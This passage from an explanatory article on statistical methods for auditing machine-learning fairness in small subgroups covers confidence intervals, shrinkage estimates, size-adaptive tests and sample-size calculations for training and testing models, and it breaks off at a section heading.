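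For 17 of the 60 verdicts, the 95% interval for the gap included the 5-point limit, so a different sample of people could easily have reversed the verdict. Sixteen of these concerned mortgages or hospital readmission, where the rarer outcome made up only 10% to 12% of the records. In the income and employment data, where it made up more than 40%, the interval excluded the limit for 23 of the 24 verdicts. The mortgage test set was larger than the income one, so its total size was not the problem. But many of the gaps in the income and employment data were also far above the limit, which makes the interval less likely to include it.

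The intervals for small groups could be very wide. A neural network that predicted hospital readmission had a 7-point gap in error rates between racial groups, with an interval from 4 to 29 points. The rates at which a simpler model flagged racial groups differed by up to 4.6 points. This gap passed the 5-point rule and was not statistically significant, but an equivalence test could not show that it was below 5 points. An auditor who reported only the pass would hide that uncertainty.

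Chance also tends to exaggerate the gap between the best and worst of several small groups. If a model's true sensitivity were 90% in each of five groups, and the test included 30 true cases per group, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities would differ by about 13 percentage points on average. With 680 true cases per group, they would differ by less than 3 points on average.

Zhang and Chu mainly wanted to find out whether a model's verdicts change when it runs at a different numerical precision. Companies often use lower precision because it is cheaper. Switching to lower precision changed 6 of the 17 unsettled verdicts and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu made this comparison after seeing the results, and the unsettled verdicts were naturally the ones closest to the limit.

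A difference of two records can decide whether a gap between subgroups is statistically significant. In one case, a language model flagged 11 of 43 readmissions of Hispanic patients as high-risk, and 200 of 1,731 readmissions of White patients. This gap was significant after adjustment for the number of groups compared (p = 0.030). A small change in the arithmetic reduced the counts to 10 and 199 and raised the p-value to 0.109. The gap was not significant under exact tests even before the change, so the original finding was an artefact of a formula that works badly for small counts.

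### Rules of thumb and tailored calculations

Zhang and Chu calculated error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including at least 30 with each outcome. This minimum reasonably excludes meaningless numbers, but error rates for a group that just meets it can still be very uncertain, as the calculations for 30 true cases showed.

Medical researchers who test risk prediction models often use a higher minimum of 100 events (people who have the outcome) and 100 non-events (people who do not). This rule comes from simulations and repeated sampling of real data. It is meant for the AUC and the calibration slope, which compares predicted with actual risk. For a full calibration curve, which plots actual against predicted risk, the usual minimum is 200 of each.

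This rule at least counts outcomes instead of records. But Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that these minimums can be too low or needlessly high, because precision also depends on the model and on the people in the test. They recommend that researchers choose the measures they care about, state the value they expect for each, and decide how wide an interval they can accept. Researchers then calculate the sample size needed for each measure and use the largest as the minimum for the study.

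Their main example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will get worse, which happened to 43% of patients. Estimating the AUC with an interval 0.1 wide takes 347 patients. Comparing the total numbers of predicted and actual events takes 423. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide takes 949, of whom 408 would get worse. The rules of 100 and 200 events would have required 233 and 466 patients.

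To see how much the extra patients improve a test, Riley and colleagues simulated many tests of a model whose predictions were exactly right. With 233 patients, the risk measured for a given predicted risk varied between tests by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range. It varied by 15 to 20 points with 466 patients and by 5 to 15 with 949. With 2,137 it still varied by 5 to 10 points, an improvement they thought might not justify the cost.

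One of their formulas shows why the frequency of the outcome matters so much. If φ is the fraction of people who have the outcome, and SE is the acceptable standard error for the ratio of actual to predicted events (on a logarithmic scale), the number of people needed is

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

With φ at 43%, the precision they chose requires 423 patients and 182 events. If only 5% of patients got worse, the same precision would require about 6,100 patients but about 300 events. For a rarer outcome, a minimum number of events would therefore have to rise much less than a minimum number of patients.

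When a model predicts a quantity rather than a yes or no, there is no rarer outcome to count, but testing the model can still take hundreds of people. In a test on 53 people, a model that predicts the intensity of back pain explained 40% of the variation, with an interval from 20% to 60%. Riley and colleagues calculate that an interval 10 percentage points wide would require 886 people.

These examples are for whole populations, but the same calculations work for a subgroup. To estimate the COVID-19 model's calibration slope for older women as precisely as in the example, a developer would need about 949 older women. The developer may need more, since predicted risks may well be more alike within a subgroup, and Riley and colleagues found that this raises the number required.

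The calculations also require assumptions about how well the model works, which a developer may know least about for the smallest subgroups. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, replace each single assumed value with a range of possible values and their probabilities. A researcher can then choose a sample size that gives a 90% chance that the interval will be narrow enough, rather than one that makes it narrow enough on average. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying such targets to minority subgroups as a matter of fairness.

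They also calculate how many people are needed to decide whether using a model does more good than treating everyone or no one. For the same COVID-19 model, this took considerably fewer people than estimating calibration precisely. A hospital that only needs to decide this for a subgroup may therefore be able to test the model on fewer people than one that will tell patients their individual risks.

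Many developers have to use data that someone else has collected. Riley and colleagues advise them to work out from the sample size how wide the intervals will be before they pay for the data or test the model. If a subgroup has 20 true cases and the expected sensitivity is 90%, the interval will run from about 70% to 97%. The developer can then look for other datasets to combine with this one, or consider methods that borrow information from other subgroups.

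## What can be concluded when a subgroup is too small?

When a subgroup is small, a test may have too little statistical power to detect a real gap in a model's performance, and chance can produce a large measured gap where no real one exists. Finding such a false gap becomes more likely as the number of small subgroups grows, because the worst measured score among them is often due to chance.

### Equal accuracy that looks unequal

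Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups of 50, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. In a test like this, the measured accuracy typically ranges from about 65% in the unluckiest group to 93% in the luckiest. Dividing the same 5,000 people into fewer groups shrinks the gap:

| Number of groups | People in each group | Typical gap between highest and lowest measured accuracy |
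|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 15 | 333 | 8 points |
| 40 | 125 | 15 points |
| 100 | 50 | 28 points |

A model that works equally well for everyone can therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands. Lum and colleagues examined six measures of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups, and all six were too high on average. A developer who believes such a figure may make a model worse for everyone to close a gap that does not exist.

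Their correction uses the variance of the groups' scores, which measures how far the scores spread around their average:

corrected variance = variance of the measured scores − average of the groups' squared standard errors

For accuracy, a group's squared standard error is Y(1 − Y)/n, where Y is its measured accuracy and n is its number of people. In the simulation this is about 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.0032. The variance of the measured accuracies is also about 0.0032, so the corrected variance is about zero, which matches the true variance. If the measured variance were 0.0050, the corrected variance would be 0.0018, and the correction would reduce the standard deviation between groups from about 7 percentage points to about 4. When the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

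A confidence interval for this variance needs a second correction. Analysts often compute intervals by *bootstrapping*: they draw people at random from the data many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result each time. This resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data. For each random sample, Lum and colleagues therefore subtract 2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n², almost twice the first correction. In 1,000 simulated tests with equal groups and equal accuracy, the 95% intervals contained the true variance 99.7% of the time with the double correction, but never with one correction or none.

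The correction can change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000. Without a correction, the intervals suggested that the model's sensitivity differed by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so they were consistent with equal sensitivity. Some groups in the test data were very small. For example, the oldest age band contained 0.1% of the people.

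The corrected variance describes the groups as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which ones the model performs poorly on. It can also be too high when groups are tiny. If every prediction in a group is right, the group's estimated standard error is zero, and the formula subtracts nothing for it.

### Borrowing from other groups

An analyst who needs an estimate for one small group can combine its own result with a prediction based on other groups. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls extreme results towards the prediction. The simplest prediction is the average over all groups. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use a regression instead, which predicts a group's score from its characteristics. Their method is a form of *empirical Bayes*, in which the data determine how strongly to shrink:

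1. Measure the model's score in each group and estimate its squared standard error, σ².
2. Split the data in two, fit the regression on one half, and use it to predict the scores in the other half.
3. Estimate A, which is how much the true scores differ from the predictions. To do this, average (measured score − predicted score)² − σ² over the groups, and use zero if the result is negative.
4. Combine the two figures for each group, with a weight w = A / (A + σ²):

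   estimate = w × measured score + (1 − w) × predicted score

5. Swap the halves and repeat.

Suppose a model is right for 70% of the older women in a minority, the regression predicts 85%, and A is 0.0025, which means that true scores typically differ from predictions by 5 percentage points. The estimate then depends on how many of these women were in the test:

| Women tested | σ² | Weight on the measured score | Estimate |
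|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 500 | 0.0004 | 0.86 | 72% |

Fogliato and colleagues tested the method mainly on language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with topics as the groups. The method's average squared error was about 30% lower than that of the measured scores alone and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. A 30% reduction has about the same effect as 43% more data. The typical reduction compared with measured scores was 19% when every group had ten questions and 14% when every group had 50.

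They also tried it on eight prediction tasks about people, with groups defined by race, age and sex. It was at least as precise as both alternatives in six of them. The regression alone did better in the other two, which used the COMPAS criminal records and students' mathematics results. Both of those tasks had fewer than ten groups, which may be too few to estimate A and fit the regression well.

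### Can borrowing erase a real gap?

Shrinkage makes estimates much more accurate for most groups, but it can make the estimate for an unusual group worse and hide the difference that an auditor is looking for. In the example with 20 women, suppose the model's true accuracy for them is 70%. Shrinkage would give an average estimate of about 82%, and the typical error would rise from about 10 percentage points to 12. If their true accuracy were 85%, as predicted, the typical error would fall from about 8 points to 2.

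The empirical Bayes intervals have a similar weakness. They were about 20% narrower than ordinary ones, but their 95% coverage holds only on average across groups. If they contained the true value 97% of the time for 19 groups and 57% of the time for the twentieth, the average would still be 95%. Fogliato and colleagues warn that testing a single group with these estimates can lead to unsupported conclusions.

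In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) simulated a US mathematics test and estimated average scores for small racial groups within states. A standard method assumed that characteristics such as race made the same difference in every state. When they used ten states that were unlike the rest of the country, the method's 95% intervals contained the true average only 50% of the time. With ten states that were more typical, the intervals still contained it only 72% of the time.

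Their alternative method estimates how much each characteristic's effect varies between states, and borrows less information from other states when the effect varies more. Its intervals contained the truth 93% of the time in both cases. Its average error in the unusual states was 10.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the standard method, but the standard method's intervals were far too narrow.

Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the raw result for 20 people is a poor estimate too, and that the shrunken estimate approaches the group's own result as data accumulates. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, note that this happens however bad the regression is, but acknowledge that the assumptions matter most in the smallest groups, where there is the least data to check them. To choose between methods, they hold back part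 of the labelled data and compare each method's estimates with it. In two datasets where they knew every outcome, this worked about as well as a separate validation sample.

The reply works when the goal is good estimates for many groups at once, for example to decide where to collect more data. It is much weaker as support for a claim that a model does not fail one particular group, because most of the evidence comes from people outside that group. An analyst should publish the group's own result and its count beside the shrunken estimate, so that readers can see how much of that estimate comes from other groups.

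### Tests that adapt to group size

Auditors often flag any gap above a fixed size, such as 10 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that this causes false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with one of two tests, depending on how much data there is.

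Suppose a model approves or denies loans. The auditor counts approvals and denials separately for the group and for everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the conventional test, which compares the gap in approval rates with its standard error.

If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test, which starts from a *prior*, an assumption about the rates made before seeing the data. Under the default prior, all combinations of rates are equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary person to each count. A computer draws many sets of rates that are plausible given the counts and calculates the gap for each set. The auditor flags the group if the range covering the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

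An example from the US income data shows why the standard test needs replacing. One group consisted of two girls under 18, and the model predicted a low income for both. Because identical predictions show no variation, the standard formula gave a narrow interval for the gap, from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points. Bootstrapping gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points.

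Some groups are so small that no result could show discrimination against them. Ferrara and colleagues call this the *resolution limit*. If a model denies 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them denied, before the test can find that it is disadvantaged, because 35 people chosen at random would all be denied about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). If the model denies 99% of applicants, the group needs about 370 members. The limit is lower when denials are less common. If the model denies 30% of applicants, six denials in a group of ten are enough.

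The Bayesian test can raise false alarms about tiny groups. Suppose a model approves 10% of applicants, including the only member of some group. With the default prior, the 95% interval for that group's approval rate runs from about 16% to 99%. This excludes the overall rate of 10%, so the auditor would conclude from one person that the model favours the group. About one in ten single-person groups would cause this false alarm. Auditors should therefore set a minimum group size even for this test, or use a prior based on earlier data.

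A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how large the gap is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called the *significant excess*, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or 0 if the interval contains zero. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 3 to 21 scores 3, while a gap of 25 points with an interval from −5 to 55 scores 0. This avoids reacting to noise, but the score for discrimination against a group below the resolution limit is always 0. Since the overall measure averages the scores of all groups, adding many tiny groups makes a model look fairer.

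### Testing many groups

The simplest way to limit false alarms when testing many groups is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 100 groups, each test uses a level of 0.05%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. This also holds when the groups overlap, as Black women and women over 60 do, although the correction is then stricter than necessary.

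Correcting for many groups makes real gaps harder to find. In the example of a model that denies 90% of applicants, correcting for 100 groups raises the resolution limit from 35 people to almost 80. Ferrara and colleagues' procedure tests each group at the same significance level, so anyone who uses it on many groups has to add a correction. Auditors can limit the loss of sensitivity by naming a few groups of concern in advance and treating everything else as exploration.

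Another approach takes the overlap between subgroups into account. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) checked 158 overlapping subgroups of intensive-care patients for differences in how well two models ranked patients by risk of death. Adu Bonsu resampled the patients 2,000 times to estimate how extreme the results would be by chance, given the overlaps. No subgroup met the full criteria for high priority, with or without this correction.

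This was weak evidence that nothing was wrong, even though the test data had about 50,000 admissions. Three-quarters of the subgroups defined by one attribute were large enough for adequate statistical power, but only 31% of those defined by two attributes were, and none of those defined by three.

If a test is unreliable for each group, no correction for multiple tests can make it reliable. In Adu Bonsu's simulations with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the procedure still found a difference 60.6% of the time. Rankings were also unstable, as the subgroups' order by priority in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with their order by gap size in another part.

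### Presumed fair or presumed unfair

When there is too little data to tell whether a model works for a group, the conclusion depends on what is presumed at the start. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) compares two presumptions. An "optimist" treats the model as fair until the data show that it performs below some minimum for at least one group, while a "pessimist" treats it as unfair until the data show that it reaches the minimum for every group.

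In their formula, the optimist looks at the top of the range m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) and the pessimist looks at the bottom, where m is the measured accuracy and n is the number of people in the group. If the minimum accuracy is 80%, the verdicts for one group would be:

| People tested | Measured accuracy | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 53% to 87% | Passes | Fails |
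| 20 | 90% | 79% to 100% | Passes | Fails |
| 200 | 70% | 65% to 75% | Fails | Fails |
| 200 | 90% | 87% to 93% | Passes | Passes |

With 200 people in a subgroup, the conclusion depends on how the model performs, but with 20 it depends on whether evaluators presume that the model works for that subgroup. Presuming that it works exposes small groups to models that may perform badly for them, while presuming that it doesn't may deny them a model that works.

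Himmelreich and colleagues set three conditions for a good measure of fairness. It should not apply a lower standard to some groups, should express one idea of fairness consistently, and should not reward developers for avoiding data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. An older measure by Michael Kearns and colleagues fails the first condition because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. If a model is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data, the gap of 0.70 shrinks to 0.007. Collecting more data on the group until it made up 20% would raise the figure to 0.14, making the developer look worse.

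They propose asking whether every group gets a good enough model instead of whether all groups get an equally good one. Under either presumption, a model's score is then the highest threshold it meets for every group. They suggest that pessimism may be more appropriate when a model could do serious harm, but they do not choose one presumption for all cases.

Judging a model by the lower confidence bound on its accuracy gives its developer an incentive to test more people. Suppose a model is right for 70% of a group. Testing 2,000 people instead of 20 would raise the lower bound from about 53% to 68%. It would also reduce the upper bound from about 87% to 72%, so a developer judged by the upper bound has a reason not to test more people.

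Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether the optimist's measure discourages data collection in practice. They gave models increasing amounts of data on the group with the lowest figure in each of 18 datasets, and the measure tended to rise. But they retrained the model at each step, so it could improve as the data grew. A developer who collects more test data without retraining can only reveal the model's faults. Himmelreich and colleagues also measured accuracy partly on people in the training data, which makes a model look better than it is.

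The pessimist's rule has problems too. If a model is right for both members of a group of two, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, so the group passes any minimum. The Wilson interval would put the bottom of the range at about 42%.

Fixing the formula also makes a good model more likely to fail, because it must then pass for every tiny group. Even with a 95% chance of passing each of 100 independent tests, it would pass all of them only 0.6% of the time. Developers could respond by merging small groups or leaving them off the list, which would defeat the purpose of testing every group. The proposed standard would also allow a model that is right for 99% of one group and 81% of another, so it can't replace a comparison between groups when equal treatment matters.

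It is still better to presume that a model is unsafe for a group until there is evidence otherwise, because anyone who claims it is safe should have evidence. Whether to use the model is a separate decision. If the alternative is a doctor who is known to miss half of all cases, a model whose performance for the group is uncertain may still be worth using with close supervision.

### Reporting on a group that is too small

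The simplest honest option is to report the result with an interval that suits small samples, however wide it is. "The model found two of three cases, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 21% to 94%" is more useful than "no significant difference". A wide interval can still be enough for a decision. If a hospital requires a sensitivity of 90% and the interval runs from 30% to 75%, the model does not meet the requirement.

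Merging groups narrows the interval but can hide differences between them, as it did with the heart-risk equations. Analysts should therefore merge groups only if they have a reason to expect them to be similar in what is being tested, such as a shared language in a test of speech recognition. They should decide which groups to merge before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose a combination that hides a failure.

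Collecting more data is better if time and money allow, and data from several years or hospitals may be enough. But more data does not help if people enter the dataset in a biased way. Kawano and colleagues showed this with people's ratings of chatbot answers, using samples in which rejected answers were about twice as likely to be included as other answers. As the sample grew, the satisfaction estimate stayed wrong, and its uncertainty intervals fell further below the rate at which they should have contained the true value.

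A few cases can still reveal why a model fails. If a speech program fails for three of the five people with a certain accent, a developer can listen to the recordings, find which sounds cause the errors, and test those sounds with new speakers. Five people are too few to establish how often the program fails, but one clear failure proves that it can. The speakers may also describe harms that an error rate leaves out, such as having to repeat themselves until they give up.

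Sometimes a test includes too few people from a group to show how well the model works for them. The developer should then publish the number of people tested from that group and say that the test supports no conclusion about them. Adu Bonsu suggests restricting a model's use as one response to a high-priority subgroup, and the same precaution makes sense here when an error could do serious harm. For example, a hospital could have a doctor check every result for patients in that group until it has enough cases to judge how well the model works for them.

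## How many people per subgroup are needed to train a model?

The number of people needed from a subgroup, such as older women, depends on how much the patterns in their data differ from everyone else's, because training data on other people can improve a model's predictions for them. It also depends on the model. *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* (Lees and Balashankar, 2019) explores minimum subgroup sizes based on a model's complexity, and argues for human intervention when an intersectional subgroup has too few members to sample adequately.

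Medical researchers have long used a simpler rule of ten people with the outcome for each predictor in the model. To predict a disease from ten predictors, they would need 100 people with the disease, or 2,000 people in total if 5% have it. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies put the number between 5 and 20 per predictor, and that all such rules oversimplify because they ignore how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome. The rule also sets no minimum for any subgroup, so all 100 people with the disease could be men.

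### What a subgroup's error consists of

Rolf and colleagues describe how a model's error for a subgroup g falls as the training data grows:

loss_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

*Loss* is a measure of error, so lower is better. The training data has n instances, of which n_g come from the subgroup.

- σ_g² n_g^(−p) is error that only the subgroup's own data can reduce.
- τ_g² n^(−q) is error that anyone's data can reduce.
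- δ_g is error that more data cannot remove, for example because the records leave out something that affects the outcome.

The exponents p and q determine how quickly the first two terms shrink. If p is 1, doubling the subgroup's data halves the first term. If p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as much data, and if p is 0.2, it takes 32 times as much.

If a developer trains a separate model for each subgroup, data from other subgroups cannot help, so τ is 0. If subgroup membership makes no difference to the prediction, σ is 0. Many cases fall in between. Suppose age and diet affect blood pressure equally in men and women, but women start from a different baseline. Everyone's data helps to estimate the effects of age and diet, but only women's data helps to estimate the women's baseline. For a simple linear model of this kind, Rolf and colleagues show that the first term shrinks in proportion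 to 1/n_g, so p is 1.

### The best share of a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford n instances and wants the lowest average loss over the population. Since n is fixed, the mix of people affects only the first term. The developer therefore has to minimise

sum over subgroups of γ_g σ_g² (α_g n)^(−p)

where γ_g is a subgroup's population share and α_g is its dataset share. Adding an instance from subgroup g lowers this sum at a rate proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)). At the best mix, the rate is the same for every subgroup, because otherwise the developer could do better by swapping an instance from one subgroup for an instance from another. Solving for the shares gives

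α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / sum of (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) over all subgroups

For example, take a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with equal σ for both groups and p = 1. The exponent is then 1/2, and the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949. The minority's best share is 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949), or 25%. If n is 10,000 and σ² is 10, the first term adds this much to the error rate:

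| Minority's dataset share | Minority | Majority | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.00 points | 0.10 points | 1.09 points |
| 10% (proportional representation) | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 50% (balance) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Proportional representation does not give the lowest average error, even though the average counts each person equally. Moving 900 of the majority's 9,000 instances to the minority would raise the majority's term only slightly and nearly halve the minority's. A developer who wants the lowest error for the worse-served group would choose equal numbers from each group here, if the other two terms are equal for both groups.

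The 25% figure depends on the assumptions. The best share falls to 19% if p is 0.5 and to 14% if p is 0.2. It rises to 40% if the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, and falls to 10% if it is one-ninth as large. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every subgroup. If p differs between subgroups, the best share changes with the size of the dataset.

### Five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the effect of subgroup shares on five datasets, three of which group people:

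| Data | What the model predicts | Subgroups | Training instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Whether a lesion is malignant | Patients 55 and over, patients under 55 | 4,092 |
| Online course records | Whether a student earns a certificate | At most secondary education, more than that | 3,897 |
| US census records | Whether income is above $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 |
| Book reviews | The rating, from 1 to 5 | History, fantasy | 50,000 |
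| Photographs | Whether the subject moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |

The researchers kept the total size of each training set fixed and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. In the skin data, the average loss rose sharply when less than 20% of the images, or about 820, came from older patients. In the photographs, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. The average loss changed less with the subgroup's share in the other three datasets, but the best mix still included some instances from each subgroup.

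Between these extremes, the average loss barely changed, although the loss for each subgroup could change considerably. A developer can therefore often improve results for one subgroup without making the average much worse. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that the average changed little across a range of mixes, using a mathematical model with four subgroups. They calculated the average of the four subgroups' accuracies for about 118,000 mixes. It was 92.1% with equal shares and at least 91.8% for a tenth of the mixes.

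Rolf and colleagues estimated the terms of their formula by training models on many combinations of subgroup size and total size, with 1,240 runs for each dataset. Among skin patients, the loss for older patients depended almost entirely on the number of older patients, while results for younger patients also improved with total size. In the three datasets without images, total size mattered more than subgroup size.

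More data can also make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images in a larger version of the skin dataset, and all its lesions were benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### Choosing a share from a pilot

A developer does not know σ, τ and the exponents in advance. Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample could reveal them, using the book reviews because that dataset was the largest. Each pilot had 2,500 reviews from each genre. They trained models on subsets of the pilot, fitted a curve for each genre, and calculated which share of history reviews in a new training set would give the lowest loss for the worse-served genre. They did this with ten different pilots:

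| Size of new training set | Recommended share across ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0002 to 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 to 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 40,000 | 0.00002 to 0.82 | 0.07 |

Compared with balanced or proportional shares, the recommended shares on average gave a lower loss for the genre the model did worse on, without raising the average loss. But a single pilot could mislead badly. For a training set of 40,000 reviews, one pilot led to a recommendation of about one history review and another to almost 33,000. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the recommendation as one signal among many, especially when the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot.

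One weakness is that they fitted the curves only to subsets with at least 250 reviews from the genre. For a new training set of 5,000, all ten pilots led to recommendations of about 200 history reviews or fewer, which meant extrapolating the curves below the range used to fit them. A developer could avoid this by never choosing fewer instances than the smallest number tried in the pilot.

### Why the fits are unstable

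These experiments date from 2021 and used small image networks, random forests and logistic regression. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) followed the same procedure with chest X-rays and confirmed that such fits can be unstable, as small changes in the data points they included could greatly change the result. For male patients, their estimate of σ was 278, with a standard deviation of 647. They think this happened mainly because some subgroups in their data gained nothing from a larger share, which leaves no clear curve to fit.

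They used straight lines instead, which were more stable. But the loss changed about twice as steeply, on average, when a subgroup's share was below 10% or above 90%. A straight line fitted to all the shares may therefore underestimate how much the first additional members would help a subgroup with a very small share.

Even when a subgroup does gain from more data, very different curves can fit the same results. Suppose a pilot gives error rates for a subgroup at four training sizes, from 100 to 800. These two curves are nearly the same over that range:

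| Training instances from the subgroup | 12 + 800/n_g | 9.2 + 108/√n_g |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 200 | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| 800 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 3,200 | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| 12,800 | 12.1% | 10.2% |

If the developer measured each error rate on 500 people from the subgroup, the standard error would be at least 1.5 percentage points, so the developer could not tell from the pilot which curve was right. To reach an error rate of 11%, the developer would need about 3,600 instances from the subgroup if the second curve were right, but no number would be enough if the first curve were right.

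The same problem affects language models. AI companies fit a formula of the same kind, with two shrinking terms and a constant, to predict how much a larger model will improve. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an example with artificial data in which two curves fit almost equally well but, at 300 times the scale of the original experiments, differ by a factor of about 75 in the computing needed to reach a given loss. In four real datasets, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from a standard procedure differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

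Few people planning a dataset would extrapolate that far, but Mlodozeniec and Frei's advice still applies. They recommend considering the full range of predictions from curves that fit almost equally well, instead of choosing one curve. Readers often cannot check how stable a published curve is. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that more than half of the papers it analysed gave little or no information about how they fitted their curves.

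### The uncertainty of one person's predicted risk

Another way to choose a sample size is to calculate how much the prediction for one person would vary if researchers trained the model on a different sample. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, do this for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability. Their method has five steps:

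1. Choose the main predictors, along with any attributes needed for fairness checks.
2. Find or estimate how often each combination of predictor values occurs in the population.
3. Assume a model that relates the predictors to the risk, using earlier studies if possible.
4. Calculate how much information an average person would add about the model's weights. This is a matrix, I, which is the average of r(1 − r)xᵀx over the population. Here x is a person's list of predictor values, starting with a 1 for the baseline, and r is that person's risk.
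5. Calculate the variance of the predicted risk for a person with values x, expressed as log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)):

   variance = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the person's log-odds. Converting its ends to probabilities gives the interval for the risk. Since n appears only once in the formula, researchers can quickly compare sample sizes.

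The simplest case is a model whose only predictor is subgroup membership. The variance is then 1 / (n_g × r(1 − r)), which depends only on the subgroup's own data. If the risk is 20%, the interval runs from about 8% to 43% with 20 people in the subgroup, and from 17% to 23% with 575.

In one example, Riley and colleagues consider a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no predictors. A standard calculation, which aims for reliable predictions over the whole population, gives a minimum of 453 people. With that many, the interval around a predicted risk is 8 percentage points wide on average. For people with all three risk factors, who make up 2.1% of the population, it runs from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every interval to 10 percentage points or less would take 9,126 people.

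Fewer people may be enough. If doctors offer preventive treatment to anyone with a risk above 6%, a person whose risk interval runs from 28% to 70% should get it, because the whole interval is above the threshold. Riley and colleagues consider 453 people enough for this threshold, but suggest about 1,224 if the threshold is 20%.

### Kidney injury and ethnicity

Their second example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive-care patients. They had records of 20,413 patients from a Boston hospital, of whom 72% were White and 2% were Asian. The model used nine predictors, including age, sex and blood test results. The standard calculation gave a minimum of 511 patients, of whom only about 13 would be Asian. Even so, the average interval would be 0.17 wide for both White and Asian patients.

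Adding ethnicity as a predictor raised the minimum to 795 patients and made the intervals very unequal. The last column shows the average chance that uncertainty puts a patient on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold:

| Ethnicity in the records | Expected number among 795 patients | Average interval width | Chance of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 575 | 0.13 | 10% |
| Unknown | 87 | 0.21 | 12% |
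| Black | 62 | 0.24 | 13% |
| Hispanic | 28 | 0.29 | 16% |
| Other | 23 | 0.32 | 19% |
| Asian | 20 | 0.35 | 19% |

Without ethnicity in the model, an Asian patient and a White patient with the same age, sex and test results get the same prediction and interval. All 511 patients help estimate every weight. With ethnicity included, the model also needs a weight for being Asian, and only about 20 patients provide direct evidence for it. The average interval over all patients is still only 0.17 wide, because most patients are White.

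The difference is probably due to the groups' assumed risks as well as their small numbers. Riley and colleagues assumed that the other ethnic groups had a higher risk than White patients, and an interval of a given width in log-odds covers more percentage points when the risk is closer to 50%.

Widths shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the average width for Asian patients from 0.35 to 0.13 would take about seven times as many patients, or 5,800, if the mix stayed the same. Recruiting a larger share of Asian patients should take far fewer, because much of the extra uncertainty comes from a single weight. The full dataset of 20,413 patients largely removes the problem.

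Rolf and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared models with and without attributes that reveal a person's subgroup. Including those attributes could make the loss rise more steeply for a subgroup with a very small share.

### Precise predictions can still be unfair

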